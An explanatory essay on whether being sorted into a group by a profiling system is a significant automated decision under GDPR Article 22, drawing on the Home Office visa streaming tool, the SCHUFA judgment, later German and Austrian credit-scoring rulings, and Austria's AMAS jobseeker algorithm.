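# Triage as a significant effect: being sorted into a group by a profiling system when a human makes the final decision

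## What triage by profile is, and the legal question it raises

Triage by profile is a way of handling large numbers of people. An automated system evaluates each person using data about them and assigns them, or their file, to a group. Staff handle the groups differently, and then a member of staff makes the formal decision. Visa offices, job centres, welfare agencies, child-protection services, lenders and employers have all used versions of it.

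Suppose a woman applies for a visitor visa, and software sorts her application into a group labelled "complex". Applications in the "routine" group go to a clerk who checks that the documents are there and usually approves them. Hers goes to an officer who reads every page, notices that two employment dates do not match, and refuses her. The officer made the decision and was free to grant the visa. But if the software had labelled her application "routine", probably nobody would have noticed the dates. This raises the question of whether it was the refusal that affected her or the sorting some weeks earlier.

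Palmiotto (2024) describes a real case of this kind in *When Is a Decision Automated?*. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers then scrutinised those rated riskier more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, before any court had heard the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool, so no judge ruled on whether that reply was good enough.

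### Profile, score, group, decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or movements. The standard commentary is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them that May. The guidelines broadly describe profiling as gathering information about people and evaluating it in order to place them in a category or group, which puts triage near the centre of the concept. Classifying people only to count them is not profiling, as when a shop breaks down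 its customers by age for its statistics and draws no conclusion about any one of them.

Profiling often produces a score, which is a number such as the estimated chance that someone will repay a loan. A triage group is the category a person is placed in, often based only on whether their score is above or below a cutoff. An applicant who scores 58 for complexity is routine in an office with a cutoff of 60 and complex in one with a cutoff of 50. Someone chose that cutoff for all applicants at once, without looking at her case. The final decision is the formal outcome that comes later, such as a grant, a refusal or a support plan.

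### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The idea is old. A French law of 1978 already barred certain automated decisions that rested on a profile of someone's personality, and an EU directive of 1995 contained a forerunner of the present article. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, drew on more than 70 rulings, enforcement decisions and pieces of guidance, and they break the rule into three conditions, all of which have to hold:

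- there is a decision about the person;
- it rests solely on automated processing;
- it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The Working Party reads the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. This matters for triage because people often do not know that a system has profiled them. An organisation may still take decisions the article covers if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

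The current wording of Article 22 is still the law, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a digital-rights network, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council presidency's April compromise text keeps the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that governments had agreed their common position. Negotiations are waiting for the European Parliament's position, which is due in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

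A visa refusal has a legal effect. The Working Party's examples of legal effects include refused admission to a country, denial of a social benefit and cancellation of a contract. Placement in a "complex" group leaves the applicant's legal rights unchanged, so it can count only as a similarly significant effect, meaning that it matters to a person about as much as a change in legal rights would.

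To judge whether a decision has a significant effect, the Working Party asks whether it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples. The Working Party adds decisions that affect access to health services or education, and those that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at "a serious disadvantage". The last phrase matters for triage because a disadvantage is less than a refusal, and being put in a bad triage group is usually a disadvantage. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) records a similar ruling, in which a court found that sending on a risk report about someone had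 a significant effect, though not a legal one.

Whether an effect is significant also depends on the person affected. A clothing advertisement aimed at women in Brussels between 25 and 35 normally has no significant effect, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to somebody already in financial trouble may have one. The Working Party conceded that it could not define the threshold precisely.

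### Human involvement before a decision, and after it

According to the Working Party, involving a human does not always take a process outside Article 22, despite the word "solely". An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies the system's profiles without influencing the result does not count. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", so someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. In practice, that person needs authority, information, skill and enough time before the decision takes effect. Review of this kind is meaningful human involvement. An override occurs when a reviewer departs from the group or recommendation that the system produced.

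Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts and regulators examined reporting lines, organisational structure and staff training to decide whether human involvement was real or nominal. They also found that, in some disputes, courts had accepted human involvement, often limited, as enough to make Article 22 inapplicable.

Even a reviewer with ample authority and time can accept a system's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. It is hard to detect in any single file, because the record looks the same whether or not the officer thought before agreeing. The EU's AI Act has provisions meant to make the people who oversee certain AI systems aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an organisation can comply with those provisions and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22. That seems right, since people can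 know about a bias and still fail to resist it.

Human review after a decision has a different legal effect from review before it. Where an automated decision is lawful because of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the outcome. Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to supply the safeguards. The Working Party describes the later reviewer in much the same terms as the earlier one, with the authority to change the decision and a duty to assess all the data thoroughly. But a refusal falls outside Article 22 if an officer properly examines the file first, whereas a review after an automatic refusal is a safeguard within Article 22, and the original refusal still counts as automated. The review may also come late, so someone who wins back a benefit will have gone without the money in the meantime.

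### What a group can change before anyone decides

Sometimes access to something depends on a person's group. If an agency offers a training course only to people in one group, everyone else loses access to the course when they are sorted, whatever an official later writes in their file.

A person's group can also determine how closely staff examine their case, as in the visa example. Suppose that one application in ten, in both the routine and complex groups, contains a discrepancy that would justify refusal. A clerk who spends five minutes on each routine application finds a fifth of these discrepancies, while an officer who spends an hour on each complex one finds them all. The office then refuses 2 per cent of routine applicants and 10 per cent of complex ones, although the two groups are equally sound. Every refusal came from a person who had read the file and had a good reason, so an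 auditor who checked them individually would find nothing wrong. If the outcome is unfair, it is because the clerk missed most of the discrepancies in the routine applications.

The same two percentages would appear if the complex group contained five times as many bad applications and staff examined both groups equally well. A gap in refusal rates is therefore not enough to show that the sorting caused it. Showing that requires knowing what would have happened to similar people in a different group.

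Triage also affects how long people wait. Hospitals sort patients by urgency only to set the order of treatment. Elsewhere delay is a side effect, but it can leave a favourable decision of little use, as when a visa arrives after the wedding it was needed for.

The group a person is sorted into may determine who handles the file, or whether anyone does. Palmiotto describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. If the automated checks produce no hit, the system issues the authorisation without human review. If there is a hit, staff in a national unit decide, so only approvals are automatic. Palmiotto also argues that Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. The result is odd, because the travellers who receive a solely automated decision have less to complain about than those who are flagged and receive a human one.

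Finally, the group a person is sorted into can shape what the reviewer sees or expects. An officer who opens a file marked "high risk" may start by looking for the risk. The system may also select which warning signs to display, so even a reviewer who studies everything on the screen sees only the signs it selected. Writing in the legal review journal Jotwell in 2022, Mireille Hildebrandt argued that a rule that covers only the last decision in a chain doesn't account for how earlier automated decisions have shaped the choices open to whoever makes it. She considered this perhaps the most significant difficulty.

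### Two readings

Hildebrandt was reviewing *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), in which Binns and Veale ask where the law should locate "the decision" in a process with several stages. There are two main answers.

On the single-decision reading, triage prepares a decision that a human then takes. The Home Office took this position, which has considerable support. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna follow on this point, distinguishes a decision from the steps that "prepare, support, complement or head off" decision-making. Similarly, in the Working Party's own example, a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account. Every large office has to sort its post, and it would be strange if each act of sorting needed its own legal exception. The rest of the GDPR also still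 applies under this reading, so the applicant can ask which group she is in, seek correction if the placement rests on wrong data, and in many cases object to the profiling.

On the separate-decision reading, the sorting is a decision of its own, complete when the system assigned the group. The officer who read the file weeks later took no part in it. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue for reading "decision" this broadly. The GDPR does not define the word, and under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". Bygrave himself describes deciding about a person as adopting an attitude or stance towards them, and calling someone complex fits that description. If only the last step counted as a decision, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by automating everything that matters and having a human take the last step.

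The guidelines also contain an example that supports this side. The Working Party imagines a business that receives tens of thousands of job applications and uses fully automated means to draw up a shortlist. It treats the shortlisting as an automated decision that needs an exception, even though the business has not yet chosen whom to hire. This example is easier than the visa case because the applicants who are sifted out never reach a human. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO) on the UK's version of the rule, goes a step further. In its example, a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO classes that triage as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved in it, although presumably a doctor sees the patients afterwards. The regulator warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision will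 easily misjudge whether its human was involved at the right point.

Davis and Schwemer acknowledge the obvious objection that a broad reading makes the word "solely" redundant. One reply is that the word would still exclude cases where a person assigns the group or properly checks the assignment before it takes effect, and that trivial sorting would fail the significance condition anyway. A defender of the single-decision reading can answer that significance is the vaguest of the three conditions and a poor one to rely on so heavily.

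The distinction affects what the woman with the mismatched dates can challenge. If the refusal is the only decision, she can challenge that, but she may well lose because the dates do not match. If the sorting was also a decision, she can ask what legal basis it had and, where Article 22(3) applies, demand that a person review her placement. Binns and Veale raised a further difficulty about another applicant who was also put in the complex group but got the visa. It is unclear whether the legal test should consider what the sorting could have done to that person or only what it did. They doubted that courts and regulators could give clear and consistent answers in many realistic cases. The EU's Court of Justice made its first attempt at an answer in 2023, in the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

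## The SCHUFA credit score: when the score counts as the decision

In July 2018 a woman applied to the German lender TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, for her score, which was 85.96 per cent. TeamBank classed that as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press account of the case, reports that SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for her.

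To calculate a score, SCHUFA matches a person with people who have comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. The bank's risk class is a second grouping, and it is the triage group in this case.

The woman, OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose which items it had counted or how heavily, because it regarded those as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions, a reply much like the Home Office's about its visa tool. The data protection commissioner of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be a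 decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

### How the Court got from a score to a decision

The Court examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn. Like Davis and Schwemer, it read "decision" broadly. It cited recital 71 and the article's wording, which covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and concluded that a "decision" can include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

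The Court dealt with the word "solely" in one paragraph. It found the condition met because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and software does the calculation. If the score is the decision, anything the bank does comes after it, and the Court did not examine what the bank's staff had done.

In assessing the effect on OQ, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court held that a score with that consequence affects the person at least significantly. It also held that calculating the score is a decision in its own right, because the score plays "a determining role" in whether the bank grants credit.

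The Court also based its ruling on what would happen if it decided the other way. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person who is subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If scoring counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe it, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. OQ would then be unable to get the information from either of them. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

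The court held that an automated calculation of how likely someone is to meet payment commitments counts as automated decision-making by the credit agency only if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. This condition is the decisive-role test.

If an agency meets the test, its scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it, because the CJEU confirmed the Working Party's view that Article 22 is a prohibition. The only German statute that might have authorised the scoring was paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that provision, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was compatible with EU law, but said that if it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal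 basis.

### Does this stretch Article 22?

A week after the judgment, a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, pointed to a weak spot in it. Software clearly produces the scores, but it is less clear that a score is a decision. The CJEU held that it is by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, so that conclusion rests on a finding of fact.

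This matters because the Court itself described the three conditions as cumulative. If a score counts as a decision because of how strongly it affects someone, the first condition adds little to the third, and anything with a large enough effect can meet both. Anyone who agrees with Bygrave that preparing a decision differs from taking one has reason to think the Court read "decision" too broadly. The argument from the gap in protection is better because it identifies a concrete loss. By the time of the judgment, OQ had been asking for an explanation for five years, and the bank that refused her could not have given her one.

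The test also has the odd consequence that the agency's legal position depends on what somebody else does later. SCHUFA might send the same score to two lenders, one that follows it and one that barely looks at it. The calculation would then be a decision only in the first case. But because Article 22 is a prohibition, an agency would need to know whether it applies before calculating the score. Perhaps this is tolerable in practice, since an agency can ask its customers how they use its scores or set conditions in its contracts.

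### How much reliance is enough

The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not have to decide how much reliance on the score it requires. Refusal in almost all cases is clearly enough, but the CJEU gave no guidance on a bank that refuses, say, 60 per cent of applicants with low scores.

A refusal rate can also mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores, but its staff also check income and existing debts and would have refused 90 of the same people on those grounds alone, so the score changed five outcomes. Staff at a second bank also refuse 95 out of 100, but they look only at the score. Both banks refuse low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases", but only the second draws strongly on the score in any ordinary sense. The visa example had the same problem, because the gap in refusal rates did not show what had caused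 it.

When OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income checks and debts. According to PPC Land, the court ruled on 19 November 2025 that Article 22 applied anyway. TeamBank requested a score for every application, and the score influenced its process at several stages. The bank also used a scorecard made specially for this loan product, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary banking does. The court reasoned that a lender with a customised score must be giving it substantial weight. That is a plausible inference, but not a measurement of how the bank behaves. The court permitted an appeal.

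Other German courts have concentrated on who has to prove what. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth was generous to claimants. If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that they decisively influenced what it did, unless the company shows otherwise. There is some sense in making the company produce the evidence, because it knows how it used the score and the customer usually does not, although businesses do pay for plenty of information that they weigh lightly.

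Two higher courts were stricter. The OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence does not meet the test. Three weeks later, the OLG München held in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) that claimants have no claim to an injunction against scoring unless they set out a decision that rested decisively on the score.

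All these courts use the German word *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". German was the language of the case, so "strongly" probably makes the test sound easier to meet than it is.

### What the agency has to explain

A second CJEU judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals with what a person can learn once the test is met. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

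An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the surrounding months, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

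This kind of answer would be useful for triage. An applicant in the "complex" group could learn that two more years in her job would have made her file routine. She could then check whether the system had her employment dates wrong or had counted something she thinks it shouldn't have.

A company cannot refuse access just because the information involves a trade secret. If it relies on trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

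The Wiesbaden court applied this to OQ's case. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must rank the data it used by influence on her score, starting with the most important item, and explain how changes to that data would have altered the result. It must also tell her whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. It may keep its formulas and the composition of its comparison groups secret. The court let the Hessian commissioner choose the enforcement measures but required him to act.

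### Austria: a possible effect is not enough

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can demand such an explanation. In December 2025 it held that a person has the right to information under Article 15(1)(h) only if there was an automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, and that the mere possibility of harm from a score is not enough. The effect can come through someone else's decision, such as that of a company that received the score, if the score played a decisive role in it. A January 2026 ruling is in line with this.

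The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this requirement on 11 June 2026, in a case about a mail-order company that had looked up a customer's credit score in April 2019. The lower court found that the company could request scores when customers wanted to pay by invoice or in instalments, and could refuse those options automatically. It thought this was enough. The agency appealed, asking whether it could really suffice that it had "somehow, somewhere, sometime" perhaps contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside because the lower court had not found that anyone took a concrete decision about this customer, or established what that decision did to them. Observing that companies pay for the scores and treat them as a decisive factor could not replace those findings. A presumption like Bayreuth's would not have saved the claim, because it concerns how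 much a score influenced a decision, not whether there was one.

Binns and Veale asked whether the law should consider what a system could have done to a person or only what it did. In Austria, the right to an explanation depends on what the system actually did. A good argument for this is that Article 22 concerns decisions about people, and if possible effects were enough, an agency might have to give everyone in its database an individual explanation. But people often want the explanation to find out whether the score harmed them. In the mail-order case, somebody would have to establish what happened at an online checkout seven years earlier.

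The rule also excludes people with good scores who want to know how an agency scores them. In May 2025, before these rulings, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ordered an agency to explain its scoring to a complainant whose scores indicated "very good creditworthiness", as PPC Land reported. Such a person would now have to point to a decision that significantly affected them and in which the score was decisive.

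On the same day in June, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in another credit case that the general economic statistics an agency uses in its calculation are not personal data about the customer, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*. The customer therefore cannot demand them on that basis, but the court left open whether the agency might have to disclose them when explaining an automated decision.

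The CJEU may get to say more about the test. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a request for a preliminary ruling on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

### A refusal within a minute, and the Digital Omnibus

In one Austrian case, there was ample evidence that a company relied on a credit score. In October 2023 a man tried, through an agent, to sign up online with an energy supplier, which obtained a score from the agency KSV1870. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, concluded that no human could have checked the application, made a decision and written the message in that time.

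KSV1870 argued that its score was a "simple recommendation" and that the supplier alone had decided. The authority still found that KSV1870 had breached Article 22 by calculating and transmitting the score. It prohibited KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, dates the decision to September 2025 and adds that the Hamburg authority also applied the SCHUFA judgment that year.

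More surprisingly, the Datenschutzbehörde dismissed the Article 22 complaint against the supplier, the company that had turned him away. But it did find that the supplier should have told him about the automated decision-making, so it presumably thought that the supplier had made an automated decision but that an exception allowed it. The supplier had argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have staff assess each one, which would make automation necessary for the contract. It had also reviewed his case afterwards and offered him a different tariff in January 2024, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

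The Digital Omnibus would strengthen that kind of defence. Under the Commission's proposed wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A supplier would no longer need to show that it received more applications than its staff could handle. The proposal does not define "decision", so the decisive-role test would probably still apply, but more of the decisions that test covers would be lawful.

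The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) expected the Council and the European Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years, because the package goes well beyond technical changes. The governments have moved faster than this estimate suggests, but the SCHUFA judgment applies until the text changes.

### Reviewers in the same organisation, and groups that refuse nobody

SCHUFA and TeamBank are separate companies. In most triage, a single organisation runs the software and employs the reviewer, an arrangement the CJEU did not discuss. Its argument about effects is easy to apply there. If officers refuse nearly everyone the software marks as a bad risk, the effect on applicants is the same whoever owns the software. The argument about the gap in protection applies only in part, because a visa office can find out how its own system works and could explain it. But if only the officer's refusal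 counted as the decision, Article 15(1)(h) would not require the office to give that explanation. Two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) applied the test to a public employment service that scores its own jobseekers.

The judgment also means that careful review may not be enough to show that a human made the decision. The Working Party's test concerns how the reviewer works, while the CJEU's concerns how strongly the outcome depends on the score. Suppose a loan officer studies each file for an hour, is free to approve anyone, and agrees with the score 97 times out of 100 because the score is good. She makes the decisions herself by the Working Party's standard, but an applicant could argue that the score itself counts as the decision under the CJEU's decisive-role test. The judgment doesn't clearly settle whether the applicant would be right.

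Groups that merely sort people are even harder to assess. In the invented visa office described earlier, nine out of ten people in the "complex" group got their visa. Only one in ten was refused, which is far from almost all cases, so the sorting fails the test if the refusal is the later act that matters. But the group completely determined how closely anyone read the file. If allocating that scrutiny is the later act, the software's role was decisive, and the dispute moves to whether closer scrutiny is a similarly significant effect. A careful reading by an officer sounds less serious than losing a loan, but in that office it made refusal five times as likely.

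## Austria's job-chances algorithm: three groups and an adviser with the last word

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use software to sort jobseekers into three groups according to their chances of finding work. The AMS would run the software, employ the advisers and pay for the support that depended on the groups. Advisers could move a jobseeker to a different group. Between 2020 and 2025 the data protection authority and two courts ruled on this arrangement four times, and the outcome changed each time. Much of the argument was about whether the advisers' power to make the final decision kept the arrangement outside Article 22.

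### From ten facts to three groups

The AMS called the system AMAS, short for a German name meaning roughly "labour market opportunities assistance system". Development began in 2016. A pilot started at the end of 2018, according to PPC Land. The AMS intended to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

The software used ten facts, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof listed in its 2023 ruling: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the jobseeker's case with the AMS had been open. From these it calculated their probability of being in work for a set number of days within a set period. This probability, known as the IC value, placed the jobseeker in one of three triage groups, which the AMS called service customers (high chances), advice customers (medium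 chances) and support customers (low chances).

Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, described the method as regression, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. A regression estimates from past jobseekers' records how strongly each characteristic was associated with finding work, and gives each characteristic a weight. The software scores a new jobseeker by adding up the weights that apply to them.

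Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper with a back problem registers as unemployed. The weights and cutoffs in this example are invented. She starts at 0.8, like everyone else. Her age group takes off 0.6, her back problem 0.7 and the weak local job market 0.4, while her apprenticeship adds 0.3 and her steady work history 0.5. The total is −0.1. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), commonly used to turn a total s into a probability, gives her a chance of about 47 per cent. If the office counts under 30 per cent as low and over 65 as high, she is in the medium group.

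Some months later she is still looking, and the length of her case lowers her total by another 0.9, to −1.0. Her chance is 27 per cent, and she is now in the low group. Her skills and her back have not changed. She might well be harder to place by then, since employers can be wary of long gaps, but she could reasonably feel penalised for the time she had spent looking.

AMAS also took no account of motivation, addiction, debts, housing or how well someone could help themselves. Its education scale had three levels, which PPC Land lists as compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship and a high school diploma. The bookkeeper's score would not have changed if she had spent two years learning payroll software.

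Under the AMS's internal guideline, advisers had to interview jobseekers about their wishes, their working lives and why they were unemployed, and discuss their chances with them. The AMAS result was meant as a starting point for that conversation. The adviser then decided which group the jobseeker belonged in and worked out a support strategy. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's view of their chances, the adviser had to record the disagreement in the support agreement.

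An AMS adviser could change the label itself, after meeting the person and before the label had any effect, whereas the visa officer in the earlier example could grant or refuse a visa but had no part in labelling the file "complex". On paper, the Austrian design is about as favourable as triage allows, so if a human's final decision can ever take a sorting system outside Article 22, it should do so here.

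### What the groups were worth

PPC Land reports that the emphasis for people with high job chances was on placing them quickly, while those with medium chances got intensive support from the full range of services. Those with low chances kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not to expensive specialised training. The medium group would have received the most funding, according to The International.

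The AMS wanted to use its money more efficiently. Someone with high chances will probably find work without an expensive course, and someone with low chances may not find it even with one, so the money should do most good in the middle. But AMAS estimated a person's chance of working, not how much a course would improve it. Suppose a course would raise one jobseeker's chance from 50 to 55 per cent and another's from 20 to 40. The second person gains four times as much, but she is in the low group and cannot take the course. Courses may help people in the middle most, but an IC value alone can't show whether they do.

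The low group keeps 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but this figure can understate what a jobseeker loses, because it appears to count measures that differ a lot in value. If the catalogue had twenty entries, the low group would lose one or two, and those would be among the most expensive. A jobseeker who never wanted to retrain would lose nothing, but the bookkeeper who hopes to become a payroll specialist would find help with her CV a poor substitute for retraining.

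A better score did not always bring more help. A jobseeker just above the upper cutoff could expect quick placement instead of the intensive support offered to those just below it. A data error that made someone's prospects look better than they were might therefore hurt them, and few people would think to complain about it.

None of this affected anyone's unemployment benefit. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof pointed out that the benefit is a legal entitlement, which the AMS decides on separately as a public authority. The AMS must also draw up a support plan for every unemployed person, but nobody has a legal claim to a particular plan or to the measures in it, and if the person and the AMS cannot agree, the AMS sets it alone. So a low placement probably took away no legal right, and Article 22 would apply only if the placement had a similarly significant effect.

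PPC Land writes that the group determined access to support measures and funding. The International says that advisers were still to decide whether someone got an expensive course for skilled workers. Both accounts can be true if an adviser had to move a low-group jobseeker up a group before offering such a course. In that case, the course was open only to those in the low group whose advisers overrode the software, so access depended heavily on how often advisers did so.

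### The ban, and its annulment two weeks early

The data protection authority opened a review of AMAS in March 2020 on its own initiative. On 16 August it prohibited the AMS from using the system as of 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

That legal basis was the authority's main concern. Austrian data protection law requires a sufficiently specific statute before a public authority can process people's data, but the AMS relied on provisions that described its aims and duties in general terms. The authority argued that a statute has to mention profiling expressly because profiling produces "informational added value", meaning information about a person that was not in the original data.

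Its second ground was Article 22. The authority accepted that the internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it considered that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could review whether staff followed them. It also thought some decisions might rest on the profile alone.

The Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the authority, annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before it was due to take effect. The court found that the algorithm added no information, because anyone who assesses a jobseeker's chances has to weigh the same facts, with or without a computer. That reasoning seems too quick. An adviser who looks at ten facts will form an impression, but she can't compare them with the records of all earlier jobseekers, and her impression isn't a number with a cutoff.

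The court took the single-decision reading of Article 22 in its simplest form, holding that the article covers only decisions taken without any human intervention. It concluded that the article did not apply because the guidelines, which it considered binding throughout the AMS, required advisers to discuss the result with the jobseeker, note any objection and then decide.

The authority had also argued that advisers would have less time for each appointment and might routinely adopt the software's value. The court replied that this confused whether the processing was lawful with whether the AMS did enough to prevent its staff from misusing the software, which was not part of the case. On that view, an organisation could defend a system by describing its intended use, and evidence of how staff actually used it would be irrelevant.

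### Why the last word did not settle it

The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the CJEU's judgment on SCHUFA before ruling partly in favour of each side on 21 December 2023.

The AMS won the argument about the legal basis. Because advising and placing jobseekers is a service and not an exercise of official power, the strict Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. The ordinary GDPR rules applied instead, and the statute was clear enough to satisfy them because it lists which data the AMS may use and for which tasks. The statute covered health data too, as the AMS processed only information about impairments that limited the work a person could do.

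The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the authority on Article 22. It had no doubt that AMAS carried out profiling. Applying the decisive-role test from the SCHUFA judgment, it held that calculating the IC value is itself an automated decision if the value decisively determines a jobseeker's group and this affects the jobseeker legally or in a similarly significant way.

The court reasoned that the adviser's final say could not prevent this, because the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say and the CJEU still treated the score as a decision. Separating the calculation from a decision it decisively influences may be only a formality.

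The court then turned to the guidelines and training. These might justify the conclusion that advisers did not assign groups *exclusively* on the basis of AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was *decisive*. An adviser who changes six groups in 100 is in much the same position as the loan officer who agreed with 97 scores out of 100. The software did not place those jobseekers alone, but its answer nearly always stood, and the adviser's training does not show why she kept it.

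This reasoning is open to challenge on one point, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not discuss what difference it makes that the AMS both produced the scores and employed the advisers who used them. SCHUFA could not tell a bank's staff how to treat its scores, whereas the AMS could instruct, train and check on its own advisers. That doesn't undermine the conclusion, since advisers can ignore instructions, but it gives an employer a kind of evidence that a credit agency lacks.

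The court annulled the Federal Administrative Court's 2020 judgment because it contained no findings about how AMAS was to be used, in particular which other factors counted, how much they counted, and what procedure advisers were to follow. The court did not find AMAS unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court had to hold an oral hearing and decide again.

If AMAS was decisive and its effect significant, it was prohibited unless an exception applied. The case involved neither consent nor a contract, and the court saw nothing in the statute governing the AMS that would authorise automated decisions. It left open whether some other legal rule might authorise them. Because one of the ten inputs was health, any exception would also have had to meet the stricter conditions in Article 22(4) for automated decisions based on sensitive data.

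### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban for the second time. According to PPC Land, the court said much more about procedure in its 30-page ruling than it had in 2020.

The court found that a personal interview always came before the assessment, so the adviser had information the software did not. Advisers learned in training to look for what AMAS missed, such as motivation, housing, debts and details of a person's qualifications. An adviser could read an explanation of why the software had assigned someone to a group. If the result looked wrong, she could ask a designated colleague, the office's "AMAS representative", to check whether it was plausible.

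The court also said advisers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value in each individual case, presumably meaning each case where their own assessment differed. Once an adviser had corrected a value, the software could not overwrite the correction. The AMS had set up monitoring of advisers' changes so that it could step in if someone routinely accepted the results. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints, but this could help a jobseeker only after the adviser had decided.

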